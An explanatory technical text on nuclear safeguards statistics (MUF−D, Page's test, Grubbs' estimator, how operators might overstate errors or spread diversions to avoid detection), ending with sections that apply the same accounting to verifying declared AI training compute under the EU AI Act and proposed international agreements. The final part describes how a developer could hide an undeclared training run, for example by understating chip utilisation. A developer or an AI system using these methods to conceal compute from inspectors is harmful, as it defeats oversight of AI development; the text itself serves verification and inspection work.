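An operator can exploit differences between containers by emptying the fullest ones. If a few of the 200 containers held 2 kg of plutonium, the operator could remove 8 kg by emptying four instead of eight. A random sample of 20 would contain at least one of the four only 35% of the time, compared with 58% for eight. An inspector could counter this by putting the fullest containers in their own stratum and checking more of them.

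Unequal contents also make D less precise if measurement errors are proportional to the amount in the container. Burr and colleagues give an example in which the random error is 10%, the systematic error is 2% and the contents vary by 50% around their average. The standard deviation of D is 310 units, compared with 271 if the errors had the same average variance but did not depend on the contents. Part of the increase comes from systematic error, because a 2% bias is a larger amount in a full container than in a nearly empty one, and its effect on D therefore depends on which containers the inspector draws. This part disappears if the inspector measures every container, but the bias itself remains.

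## A mixed-oxide plant followed over many balance periods

An operator who wants 8 kg of plutonium can take it over a year, removing 1.3 kg in each two-month balance period and hiding each portion with small falsifications. To detect this protracted falsification, the inspector has to evaluate a series of MUF−D values together. Picard and Pillay (1989), in *International safeguards for a MOX facility*, worked out the theory at Los Alamos and applied it to a modern plant for mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel. They found that inspectors can often adapt methods designed for a series of MUF values to MUF−D.

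*Materials Accounting and International Safeguards for MOX Facilities*, a companion paper by Pillay, Picard and Hafer (1989), describes a mixed-oxide plant that resembles an automated production line at Hanford in Washington State and processes about 2.5 tonnes of plutonium a year. The limit of error of MUF for two months is about 2.1 kg of plutonium. If that limit is two standard deviations, as is usual, σ(MUF) is 1.05 kg, or 0.25% of the plutonium processed in those two months.

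In the low-enriched uranium plant, MUF−D was slightly more precise than MUF. In the mixed-oxide plant, the standard deviation of MUF−D is more than five times that of MUF, or at least 5.25 kg. One reason is that the inspector uses non-destructive measurements, which are less precise. Another is that many containers stay in storage from one stocktaking to the next. The operator carries their old values forward, so these values cancel in MUF and add nothing to its variance. But the inspector has to measure these containers too, because someone could have emptied one without changing its book value.

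Pillay and colleagues use the three-part variance of MUF−D from *Notes on the MUF-D statistic*. The parts are the variance the inspector's own balance would have if every item were measured, the variance added by measuring only a sample, and the variance added by uneven falsification.

If the operator evenly falsifies 8 kg within one two-month period, a test of MUF−D with a 5% false alarm probability has at most a 45% chance of detecting it. If the operator falsified nothing, a loss of the same 8 kg would raise MUF by 7.6 standard deviations, and detection would be practically certain. Pillay and colleagues likewise concluded that accounting at such a plant is excellent at revealing losses when the records are not falsified, but less effective at revealing falsification.

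Plutonium is also lost slowly through radioactive decay. The isotope plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14 years, and if the operator does not write off the decay carefully, the missing amount looks like protracted diversion. The inspector has no item to re-measure for this write-off and can only check the calculation.

### How one balance affects the next

The ending inventory of one period is the beginning inventory of the next. If the inspector measures it 2 kg too high, MUF−D comes out 2 kg too low in the first period and 2 kg too high in the second. Sampling error has the same effect, because the inspector checks one sample of this inventory for both periods. Successive values therefore tend to move in opposite directions. A calibration error that persists from period to period moves them all in the same direction.

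This makes a great difference to the yearly total. Suppose that the standard deviation of each two-month MUF−D is 5.25 kg and that the operator falsifies 8 kg over six periods. The table shows what a single test on the total would achieve if all the error were of one kind:

| Source of the error | σ of the yearly total | Chance of detecting 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory measurements | 5.25 kg | 45% |
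| Errors drawn afresh in each period | 12.9 kg | 15% |
| The same error in every period | 31.5 kg | 8% |

In the first row, the errors in the five intermediate inventories cancel, leaving only those at the start and end of the year. A real plant has all three kinds of error.

### Page's test on six balances

To look for a loss during the year, the inspector first removes the correlation between balances. Let X_j be MUF−D in period j. The inspector predicts X_j from the earlier values, assuming that nothing is missing, and divides the difference by its standard deviation:

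Y_j = (X_j − predicted X_j) / (standard deviation of the difference)

Without diversion, these residuals are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. The inspector then adds them up with Page's test, a cumulative-sum test from industrial quality control:

P_j = max(0, P_{j−1} + Y_j − k), starting from P_0 = 0

The test signals when P_j exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting k each time stops P from drifting upwards when nothing is missing, and resetting negative sums to zero prevents a run of low results from hiding a later loss. The best k is half the shift the inspector wants to detect, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

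As an invented example, take a plant where all the error comes from measuring inventories, with an independent error of 1 kg (one standard deviation) at each stocktaking. A balance that comes out higher than predicted suggests that the inspector measured the ending inventory too low, so the next balance will probably be low. The difference U_j between the actual and the predicted balance is then

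U_1 = X_1

U_j = X_j + ((j − 1)/j) × U_{j−1}

and its standard deviation is √((j + 1)/j) kg. For six periods and k = 0.5, a threshold of h = 2.6 gives a yearly false alarm probability of about 5%.

Now let the operator falsify 0.8 kg in every period. With some invented measurement errors added, the inspector might find:

| Period | MUF−D (kg) | U (kg) | Y | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.06 | 0.56 |
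| 2 | −0.3 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.40 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 3.00 | 2.68 | 4.19 |
| 5 | −0.8 | 1.60 | 1.46 | 5.15 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 3.03 | 2.81 | 7.46 |

Page's test signals after the fourth period. No single balance would have raised an alarm, since each has a standard deviation of 1.41 kg and the threshold for even a single test at 5% is 2.33 kg. The yearly total is 5.4 kg, or 3.8 standard deviations, so a test on the total also signals, four months later than Page's test.

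If the inspector divided each balance by 1.41 kg and accumulated the results without the transformation, P would never exceed 1.4, which is too low to trigger an alarm.

### One test a year or twelve

With an honest operator, twelve independent monthly tests, each with a 5% false alarm probability, would raise at least one false alarm in 46% of years. To keep the yearly figure at 5%, each test's probability must fall to 0.43%, which raises its threshold from 1.645 to 2.63 standard deviations. Sandia National Laboratories' *Exercise 4*, a tutorial for safeguards software that includes Page's test, describes an average of 5% per year as the common setting.

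Monthly balances do not make detection more likely than a yearly one if the operator spreads the loss over the months in the way that best avoids detection, though some specialists in the 1980s believed they did. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) describes the proof, which uses the same argument as the earlier one for dividing a loss between MUF and falsification. Each month's share of the loss is proportional to the sum of that month's row in the covariance matrix, and the most powerful test against this pattern uses the yearly total.

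The operator may do best to spread the loss unevenly over the year. In one of their examples, where inventory errors dominate, the operator would take about a quarter of the loss in the first month, a quarter in the last and 5% in each of the other ten. The year's opening and closing inventories each enter only one of the twelve balances, so the inspector cannot use a neighbouring balance to recognise errors in them.

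Bonner and colleagues also simulated thirteen tests for a plant that reprocesses fuel electrochemically and receives 4 kg of material a month. They tested the operator's balances, but point out that the same methods apply to MUF−D. In the table, the slow loss is 0.3 standard deviations of a monthly balance in each of twelve months, and the sudden loss is three standard deviations in the sixth month. The yearly false alarm probability is 5%. The rows for the yearly total follow from the correlations they report.

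| Loss and test | 40 kg inventory | 4 kg inventory | 4 kg inventory, systematic errors doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, yearly total | 73% | 13% | 10% |
| Slow, Page's test on residuals | 71% | 9% | 7% |
| Slow, best possible test | 82% | 15% | 11% |
| Sudden, yearly total | 60% | 11% | 9% |
| Sudden, Page's test on residuals | 99% | 63% | 93% |

The paper gives the inventory in the last case as 40 kg, but the printed correlations fit 4 kg. One standard deviation is a different number of kilograms in each column, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The best possible test requires the inspector to know in advance how the operator will spread the loss, so it serves only as an upper limit.

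Page's test is far better than the yearly total at detecting the sudden loss, but slightly worse at detecting the slow one. If the sudden loss comes in the sixth month, Page's test can also signal it months before the end of the year. It does less well when the loss comes in the last month, because no later balances can add to the evidence, and with the large inventory its detection probability falls to 56%. Running two versions of the test together, one with a large k and a small h for sudden losses and the other with a small k and a large h for slow ones, raises this to 80%. The pair detects the slow loss with 74% probability, which is no worse than the yearly test.

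In *Incorporation of Page's Test in the Separation and Safeguards Performance Model*, Cipiti, McDaniel and Burr (2014) call Page's test well accepted and effective against both kinds of loss. For slow losses, the table supports this only where persistent errors are small.

An operator can also spread a diversion over more than one year. Burr and colleagues point out that most studies assume one decision a year, and that diverting half a significant quantity in each of two years is harder to detect than diverting a whole one in a single year. If a yearly test has a 95% chance of detecting a diversion of 8 kg, it has only a 50% chance of detecting 4 kg. Over two years, the chance of at least one alarm is about 75% if the results are independent, though the operator has to wait twice as long for the material.

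### Why a persistent bias hides a slow loss

Suppose nobody had taken anything from the invented plant, but the inspector's instrument had read the shipments 0.8 kg low in every period. The six MUF−D values would be the same, and both tests would raise a false alarm. To avoid this, the inspector has to include the possible bias in the variance.

If the bias has a standard deviation of 0.8 kg per period, the standard deviation of the yearly total is

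√(2 + (6 × 0.8)²) = 5.0 kg

instead of 1.41 kg. The total of 5.4 kg is then only 1.1 standard deviations above zero and does not signal. Page's test fails too. When the inspector recalculates the residuals with the bias included, P never exceeds 0.9. By the end of the fifth period, the inspector's best estimate is that bias adds 0.78 kg to each balance, almost exactly the amount that the operator has been taking. Each new prediction includes this estimate, so the loss largely disappears from the residuals.

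Waiting longer does not solve the problem, because a persistent bias sets a detection floor for the loss per period. After n periods, a constant loss of L per period adds up to nL, but a bias with standard deviation b gives the total a standard deviation of at least nb. The accumulated loss therefore never exceeds L/b standard deviations of the total, and no other test on the same balances can overcome this limit. If L equals b, the detection probability stays below 26% at a 5% false alarm probability, however long the series.

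A sudden loss is different, because a bias that is the same every month is predictable and largely drops out of the residuals. Page's test therefore detects the sudden loss more often in the last column of the table than in the middle one, even though the last column has larger systematic errors.

Recalibration helps if it really produces a new, independent error each time. In the invented plant, the standard deviation of the yearly total would then be √(2 + 6 × 0.8²), or 2.4 kg. With that standard deviation, 5.4 kg would again raise an alarm.

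The inspector also has to know how large the errors are. Bonner and colleagues repeated their simulation for the plant with the large inventory, assuming that the estimates of the random and systematic errors were uncertain by 30% and 50%, respectively. The loss was one standard deviation in each of four consecutive months. The detection probability for Page's test on residuals was between 96% and 100% in 95% of the simulations. For a test on the running total, the corresponding range was 11% to 92%.

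## Repeated inspections: estimating the errors from paired data

Inspectors estimate the error sizes from the paired measurements of earlier inspections. According to Bonner and colleagues, these inspections last about a week and take place once or a few times a year, so the estimates combine several years of data. The estimates rely on the fact that random errors change from item to item, while a calibration error typically stays the same throughout one inspection and changes before the next.

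### Scatter within an inspection and shifts between inspections

Bonner and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data from five inspections, each with ten operator–inspector pairs. The items contain about 100 units each, and the errors have these standard deviations:

| | Operator | Inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | 1 | 3 |
| Systematic error, new in each inspection | 0.1 | 1 |

During one inspection, the systematic errors shift all ten differences by the same amount. The variance of the ten differences around their own average therefore contains only random errors. The average of this variance over the five inspections, W, has an expected value of

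σ_RO² + σ_RI² = 1 + 9 = 10

where R stands for random, O for the operator and I for the inspector.

The average difference also shifts from one inspection to the next. The variance of the five averages, B, contains the systematic errors (S) and whatever random error remains after averaging ten items:

σ_SO² + σ_SI² + W/10 = 0.01 + 1 + 1 = 2.01

The inspector can therefore estimate the combined systematic variance as B − W/n, where n is the number of pairs per inspection.

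Half of B comes from random error in this example, so the estimate of the systematic variance is unreliable. If the errors are normal, B is smaller than W/10 in about 26% of such data sets, which makes the estimate negative. Burr and colleagues simulate the same number of pairs with an inspector's systematic error of 3% and a combined random error of 1.1%. With these values, the estimate would almost never be negative. They chose the large systematic error to make the shifts easy to see in a plot.

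### Dividing the random error between the two parties

The variance of D depends only on the two parties' combined errors. But MUF contains only the operator's errors, so the inspector also needs to know how much of W comes from each party. Repeated measurements of the same item would show this directly, but inspection data rarely include any. In 1948 the statistician Frank Grubbs published a method that works without them.

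For an item with true content X, let x be the operator's value and y the inspector's. Within one inspection the systematic errors are constant and do not affect the variances. If the random errors are independent of each other and of X,

var(x) = σ_X² + σ_RO²

var(y) = σ_X² + σ_RI²

cov(x, y) = σ_X²

The covariance measures how far the two parties' values rise and fall together. An unusually full drum raises both values, but a random error raises or lowers only one of them, so the covariance contains only the variation in the true contents. Subtracting it gives Grubbs' estimator:

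σ_RO² = var(x) − cov(x, y)

σ_RI² = var(y) − cov(x, y)

The IAEA's 1982 manual applies this to samples from 18 containers of grinder sludge. A laboratory split each sample and measured the percentage of uranium in one half by titration and in the other by spectrophotometry. These are the results for the first four containers:

| Container | Titration | Spectrophotometry | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
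| 1 | 75.44 | 73.96 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 77.46 | 75.98 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 72.22 | 74.15 | −1.93 |
| 4 | 75.85 | 75.98 | −0.13 |

For these four containers alone, the variances are 4.82 for titration and 1.24 for spectrophotometry, and the covariance is 1.71. The estimated error variances are then

titration: 4.82 − 1.71 = 3.11

spectrophotometry: 1.24 − 1.71 = −0.47

A true variance cannot be negative. The estimate is negative here because the four spectrophotometric results happen to lie close together. With all 18 containers, the estimates are 2.12 for titration and 4.43 for spectrophotometry, so spectrophotometry is the less precise method, even though it seemed to have no error when only four results were used.

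Real inspections often provide no more data than this. Burr and colleagues show four pairs from each of three inspections of uranium dioxide drums. In two of the inspections, the inspector's values tend to fall as the operator's rise. The covariance, which is used to estimate the variation in the drums' contents, is then negative, although the true variation cannot be. Subtracting it makes the error estimates for both parties too large.

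When an estimated error variance is negative, the manual sets it to zero and attributes the whole variance of the differences to the other party. For the first four containers, this gives error variances of 2.64 for titration and zero for spectrophotometry. The manual also sets a negative covariance to zero.

Grubbs' estimator works best when the items are nearly alike. The variance of the estimate for the operator is

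(2σ_RO⁴ + σ_RO²σ_RI² + σ_X²(σ_RO² + σ_RI²)) / (n − 1)

With five inspections of ten pairs, the divisor is 45 instead of n − 1. In Bonner and colleagues' example, the operator's random variance is 1. If the items vary by 1 unit, the estimate of that variance has a standard deviation of 0.68. If they vary by 10 units, the standard deviation is 4.7 and the estimate is useless, because it is a small difference between two large and uncertain numbers. The true contents cancel in the differences between paired measurements, so the variance of those differences does not have this problem. Burr and colleagues therefore also estimate the combined errors from the relative differences alone, which works well however much the items vary.

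An inspector who already knows the variance of their own measurement errors could subtract it from the variance of the differences to estimate the operator's error variance. The manual shows that this can be worse than using Grubbs' estimator, which ignores the known variance. The variance of the differences depends on the particular errors the inspector made in this sample, and subtracting a long-run average does not remove their effect. Grubbs' estimator is better when the items vary little compared with the inspector's errors. In the sludge example, it would be better for titration even if the spectrophotometric variance were known to be 4.

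The systematic errors are harder to separate. With a single set of paired data, the manual's method gives only their sum, unless one party's error is known or both are equal. With several inspections, Bonner and colleagues estimate each party's systematic variance from how much its own average changes between inspections, after subtracting the part due to random errors and varying contents. Their method assumes that every inspection measures the same kind of items. If the drums really became fuller from year to year, both parties would appear to have larger systematic errors than they do.

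### What uncertain variances do to the test

In another simulation with five inspections of ten pairs, Bonner and colleagues found that the estimate of the operator's random error had a relative standard deviation of 11% when the errors were normal and 37% for one non-normal distribution. The estimate of the systematic error had a relative standard deviation of about 50% for every distribution they tried. More pairs per inspection would not improve the systematic-error estimate much, because five inspections provide only five values of that error.

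Suppose that systematic error dominates and the inspector estimates its standard deviation from the average differences in five earlier inspections. Underestimates cause more false alarms than overestimates prevent. Dividing a new difference by the estimate gives a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution, so a threshold of 1.645 estimated standard deviations has a false alarm probability of 8.8% instead of 5%.

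The inspector can bring the false-alarm rate back to 5% by raising the threshold to 2.13 estimated standard deviations. But the test then detects a loss of 3.29 true standard deviations only about 85% of the time, compared with 95% for a test with known errors.

Poor estimates also lead to the wrong sample size. In the stratum of 200 containers, the inspector needs to measure 22 to reduce the standard deviation of D to 2.4 kg, the value required to detect 8 kg with 95% probability. Burr and colleagues simulated how far from 22 the sample size would be if the inspector calculated it from estimated measurement errors. With two pairs from each of two earlier inspections, the root-mean-square error in the sample size was about 13 containers. With five pairs from each of three inspections, it was 8. Even with 100 pairs from each of five inspections, which they consider unrealistic, it was about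 6.

Uncertain errors also affect the simpler tests on a series of balances. Bonner and colleagues simulated a four-month loss. Testing each monthly balance separately has a 15% chance of detecting it when the errors are known. With uncertain errors, the calculated probability was between 9% and 41% in 95% of the simulations. Testing each residual separately has an 82% chance of detecting the loss with known errors, and a range of 59% to 99% with uncertain ones.

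### Constrained and Bayesian estimators

The simplest improvement is to rule out impossible results. A constrained estimator can require that both random variances be at least zero and that they add up to the variance of the differences. In the limited tests that Bonner and colleagues describe, estimators with the sum condition had smaller errors than Grubbs' original estimator.

They also propose approximate Bayesian computation. Before looking at the data, the inspector chooses a prior distribution, which describes what error sizes are plausible. For instance, the prior could make it likely that the operator measures more precisely than the inspector. A computer draws many sets of error sizes from the prior and simulates inspection data for each. It keeps the sets whose simulated data most resemble the real data, judged by summary figures such as Grubbs' estimates. In the published simulations,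 it kept 1% of the sets. The spread of the remaining error sizes shows how uncertain the result is.

In these simulations, the 95% intervals contained the true error size 95% of the time, even when the errors were not normal. But they contained it only about 90% of the time when the true error sizes varied 1.3 times as widely as the prior assumed.

The method makes good use of small data sets, but it cannot make up for missing inspections. The range of plausible error sizes remained wide with three pairs from each of three inspections and was fairly narrow with ten pairs from each of ten.

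### An operator who overstates its errors

Operators tell the inspector how large their measurement errors are before an inspection. A dishonest operator can overstate them so that a large discrepancy looks like measurement error.

In the stratum of 200 containers, the operator's random error is 1%, and the item-by-item test signals at a shortfall of 154 g. If the operator claimed a random error of 8% and the inspector believed it, the threshold would rise to 283 g. If the operator took 0.2 kg from each of 40 containers, the chance of detection by this test would fall from 98% to less than 20%, and the chance of detection by D would fall from 82% to about 58%.

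The manual therefore checks the declared random error against the scatter of the differences. It divides the sum of their squared deviations from their average by the variance that both parties' errors should produce:

χ² = Σ (d_j − average d)² / (σ_RO² + σ_RI²)

If the stated variances are correct and the errors are normal, this follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. In the manual's example, an inspector has re-measured 19 cans of uranium dioxide powder. The squared deviations add up to 21,273 g², and each party has a stated random error of 19 g, or a variance of 361 g². The result is

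χ² = 21,273 / 722 = 29.5

For a test at the 5% level, the limits are 8.2 and 31.5. The statistic lies between them, so the inspector accepts the declared error. A value above 31.5 would mean the differences scatter more than the declared errors can explain. A value below 8.2 would mean they scatter too little, as the inspector would expect if the operator overstated its errors. The manual assumes that the inspector's variance is well known from experience, so a failed check casts doubt on the operator's figure.

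With only 19 cans, the operator could declare a much larger random error and still pass this check. For the same data, χ² would stay above 8.2 until the stated variances added up to about 2,585 g², so the operator could have declared 47 g instead of 19 g. With 100 cans, the stated variances could add up to only about 35% more than the observed variance.

The same kind of check is even weaker for systematic errors. With five inspections, it would accept a variance about eight times the observed variance of the inspection averages (a standard deviation almost three times as large). But the operator's systematic errors cancel in MUF−D, so exaggerating them does not raise that test's threshold.

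Falsification can also produce the scatter expected from an exaggerated error. Taking 0.2 kg from 40 of the 200 containers adds 6,400 g² to the variance of the differences. The real random errors bring the total to 9,000 g², close to the 8,900 g² expected from an operator's error of 8% and an inspector's error of 5%, so the check would probably find nothing wrong. Grubbs' estimator would attribute the extra scatter to the inspector's random error, because the missing material lowers the inspector's values and leaves the declared ones unchanged. An inspector who knows this error well might notice that the estimate is too large. But Bonner and colleagues point out that the estimator does not account for falsification, and they intend it for data that show no evidence of it.

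The inspector therefore also needs to know what error is reasonable for this kind of measurement. In 1982 the IAEA had no standards for individual combinations of method and material, but it had standards for the standard deviation of MUF, such as the 0.3% limit for uranium fuel plants. The agency thought most plants could easily meet this limit with well-known methods.

If the standard deviation calculated from the operator's figures exceeds the limit, the inspector uses the limit to test MUF and informs the state that the measurements do not meet the standard. In the low-enriched uranium plant, the limit lowers the alarm threshold for an operator who claims 1% errors from 3,948 kg to 1,184 kg. The plant's actual errors give a threshold of 349 kg, so an operator with precise measurements can still more than triple the threshold by overstating the errors up to the limit.

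The manual suggests judging the inspector's measurements in a similar way, and says this may be more important, because the precision of D limits how well the IAEA can verify a large plant.

Inspectors now also have benchmarks for measurement errors, most recently the IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022). *International Target Values – Moving Forward with the Continuous Review Process* describes them as reference values for the state of practice, which inspectors, operators, laboratories and instrument developers can use to judge their own performance. A network of more than 100 experts now supports regular reviews of the values. An operator who claimed a random error of 8% for a method that normally achieves 1% would have to explain why. But because a target value describes what is achievable in general, inspectors cannot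 tell from it whether a particular operator does better and is hiding the difference.

### Why paired data cannot show a shared bias

All these estimates and checks use differences between the operator's and inspector's measurements, or compare how much those measurements vary. A constant bias shared by both parties doesn't affect the results, because it cancels in the differences and leaves the variation unchanged.

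If the operator and the inspector both overstate the uranium in the pellets by 0.1%, the low-enriched uranium plant appears to have shipped 239 kg more than it did. This lowers both MUF and MUF−D by 239 kg and leaves D unchanged, so a real loss of the same size would not show up in any of the three. More inspections would not reveal the loss, because the bias is the same every time.

A shared error that changes from item to item is just as hard to find. Moisture in some of the drums, for example, might make both parties' results too high for those drums, and Grubbs' estimator would count the error as a real difference in content.

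A bias that only one party has does appear in the average difference, but the difference cannot show which party has it.

The manual says that information about systematic errors normally comes from measuring standards, items with a known content. If both parties measure a standard and find 0.1% too much, the shared bias is visible even though they agree with each other. The standard must be independent of the one they used for calibration. Otherwise, an error in its stated value would affect both the calibration and the check.

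Standards also differ from the material in the plant. Measuring a uniform standard cannot reveal that both parties take their powder samples from the richer part of a drum. Portable gamma detectors have a similar problem. They calculate enrichment from the rate at which gamma rays reach the detector, assuming that the item is uniform and that its container absorbs about as much radiation as the calibration containers did. If the plant's drums had thicker walls than expected, both parties would measure too little U-235 with these detectors, even though they measured the standards correctly.

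Bonner and colleagues compare the errors predicted from calibration and physical principles with the errors found in paired data. When the paired data show larger errors, they call the part missing from the prediction "dark uncertainty". For example, the random error of gamma measurements on drums of uranium dioxide appears larger than predicted. But the comparison reveals only errors that make the operator and inspector disagree, so a bias they share can go undetected even when prediction and data match.

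Finding such a bias requires a method that works differently. Laboratory analysis of a sample does not depend on the drum's thickness, and a measurement of the whole drum does not depend on where the sample was taken. Operators often use laboratory analysis and inspectors often use portable detectors, so the inspector's instruments, though rougher, share fewer errors with the operator's than instruments of the same type would.

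A third method also makes it easier to estimate random errors. With three methods there are three sets of differences, and the true contents drop out of all of them. If v₁₂ is the variance of the differences between methods 1 and 2, and so on, the random variance of method 1 is

(v₁₂ + v₁₃ − v₂₃) / 2

In an example from the manual, three laboratories measure the percentage of uranium in metal turnings. The variances of the differences are 43.7 for laboratories 1 and 2, 12.5 for 1 and 3, and 35.8 for 2 and 3. The random variances are therefore 10.2 for laboratory 1, 33.5 for laboratory 2 and 2.3 for laboratory 3, which is the most precise. With only two laboratories, an analyst would have had to separate their errors from the variation between the turnings.

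However, the third method can expose a shared bias only if its own systematic error is small. By the power formula, detecting a bias of 0.1% with 95% probability and a 5% false alarm rate requires a standard deviation of at most 0.03%. In the low-enriched uranium plant, the systematic error of the inspector's scale alone is 0.044%, so another scale of the same quality could not reliably detect the bias that hides 239 kg, no matter how many pellets the inspector weighed.

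## A declared AI training run: comparing reported and measured compute

A company that trains an AI model can declare how much computing it did, as a plant declares how much uranium it holds. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers, used to train a model. Regulators use this total as a rough indicator of a model's possible capabilities because they can estimate it before anyone tests the model. An inspector might want to know whether the declared total is true and whether the same chips also trained something undeclared, questions similar to those in nuclear accountancy.

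### Two ways to calculate training compute

A language model consists of a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, it processes text in small pieces called tokens, and the parameters change so that its predictions improve. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, explain the usual estimate. Passing a token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters, the backward pass, takes about four more. Hence

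training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 400 billion parameters and 13 trillion tokens would need about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

One can also start from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. For the rest of the time they are waiting for data from memory or for the results of earlier steps. When developers train language models, utilisation is typically between 20% and 60%. Suppose that a data centre has 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, close to that of Nvidia's H100. If they run for 90 days at 40% utilisation, they perform

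10,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

which is enough to train the model above.

The parameter formula leaves out some of the computation on long texts. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues consider this difference of about 6% small, and it is small for reporting purposes. The hardware formula counts all the operations the chips perform, whatever the training method, but it cannot show what the operations were for. Its result also depends on the number format, because chips typically perform twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

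Erben and colleagues mention comparing the two estimates as a possible check on a declared figure. This works only if the utilisation comes from an independent source. Developers often calculate utilisation from tokens processed per second, using the parameter formula. The two estimates then agree automatically, even if a third of the chips were busy with something else.

### What the EU asks developers to report

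The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. The developer must also evaluate the model, protect it against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. The Act does not forbid training runs above the threshold.

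The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow developers to use either formula. The estimate must, in the developer's best judgement, be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and the developer must document the method and its uncertainties. The margin is wide partly because developers may have to make the estimate before training is complete. The obligations took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers for breaches took effect a year later.

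A developer who reports 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore have used up to 1.17 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. For a declared run of 3.1 × 10^25, the margin is 0.93 × 10^25 in either direction, nearly as large as the threshold.

The figure also depends on what counts as training. The European Commission includes the compute used to generate synthetic training text, even text the developer later discarded, unless the text is publicly accessible. It excludes safety tests, failed experiments and calculations that chips repeat to save memory. Erben and colleagues would have preferred to exclude synthetic text because developers can easily reuse it in other training runs, though they note that the Act itself lists it.

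The guidelines also set a smaller threshold for modified models, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. A company that modifies somebody else's model generally counts as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot know the original figure and the model carries systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

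Each of these estimates covers a single model, so even a perfectly accurate estimate would not show whether the developer's chips had also trained another model.

### Compute accounting

Proposals for verifying international agreements try to cover everything the chips do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers an agreement that forbids training runs above a certain size. In its version of compute accounting, a data centre's operator keeps a register of what the chips do, and an inspector verifies as much of the register as possible. The operator then has to show that too little unverified chip time remains for a forbidden run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the same idea, in which verified workloads add up to the total capacity of the data centres.

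If the agreement forbade undeclared runs of 10^25 FLOP, the operator of the 10,000 chips would have to account for at least 2.1 × 10^25 of the 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 68%.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper published by the research organisation RAND, set out three ways to make the comparison. Two of them use physical measurements such as power draw. The remaining one compares chip-hours, which are easier to count than operations. The inspector takes the operations in the declared work and calculates how many chip-hours they should have needed:

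chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

The inspector assumes a high utilisation because an operator who works more efficiently than the inspector expects has chip time to spare. In the example, the chips are available for 21.6 million chip-hours. If the inspector assumes 40% utilisation but the operator reaches 50%, the operator can finish the declared 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 17.3 million chip-hours. The remaining 4.3 million are enough for a secret run of 0.78 × 10^25 FLOP, and the accounts still balance.

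The opposite mistake, overestimating utilisation, harms honest operators. If the inspector assumes 50% and the operator reaches only 40%, the same 4.3 million chip-hours seem to be missing even though the operator has hidden nothing. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors assume the best utilisation achievable in practice, rather than a large overestimate, and help less efficient operators reach it.

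### The balance in terms of MUF and D

Compute accounting is similar enough to a material balance that one can describe it using MUF and D. This translation is an illustration and does not come from any of these proposals.

| Nuclear plant | Data centre |
|---|---|
| Receipts | Operations the chips perform in the period, calculated from their number, running time, peak speed and utilisation |
| Shipments | Operations used for declared work |
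| Beginning and ending inventory | None, because unused chip time cannot be stored |
| Stratum | One kind of work, such as training a model or running a finished one |
| Item | A segment of a training run between two saved versions of the model |
| MUF | Operations performed minus operations declared |
| Inspector's measurements | Re-running a sample of segments, and an independent estimate of the operations performed |
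| D | Declared minus inspected values, with the signs they have in MUF |
| Missing amount | Operations used for undeclared work |

Suppose that the chips perform 3.1 × 10^25 operations, of which 2.1 × 10^25 go into a declared training run and 1.0 × 10^25 into a secret one. With perfect measurements, the books could look like this (in units of 10^25 FLOP):

| What the operator does | Declared total | Declared work | MUF | D | MUF−D |
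|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifies nothing | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Overstates the declared run | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Understates utilisation | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

The first row is diversion into MUF, in which the operator hopes the gap will pass as an error in the utilisation. In the last row, the operator claims that the chips reached 27% of their peak speed when they actually reached 40%. Re-running the declared work would not expose this lie, because the declared work is genuine. An inspector who accepted the operator's utilisation figure would find MUF, D and MUF−D all equal to zero. The inspector therefore has to check both sides of the balance, as in a fuel plant, where re-measuring the pellets shipped would not reveal a false figure for the powder received.

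### Re-running part of the declared work

The operator keeps saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, together with the training data and the program, so that the inspector can re-run parts of the training. The inspector chooses two neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeats the training between them and compares the result with the later checkpoint. Once the model is in use, the inspector can also re-run it on a random sample of past inputs to check its answers. Because the material is highly secret, the re-running must take place in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected the method to need one to five years of development.

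The inspector needs far fewer chips than the operator. If the declared run of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP consists of 1,000 equal segments, re-running ten of them takes 1% of the original compute, which is 100 chips running for 90 days at the same utilisation.

A small random sample is likely to reveal a large fabrication. To hide a secret run of 10^25 FLOP, the operator would have to invent about 322 of the 1,000 segments. If an invented segment always fails to reproduce, a random sample of eight has a more than 95% chance of including at least one. The calculation is the same as the one for emptied containers.

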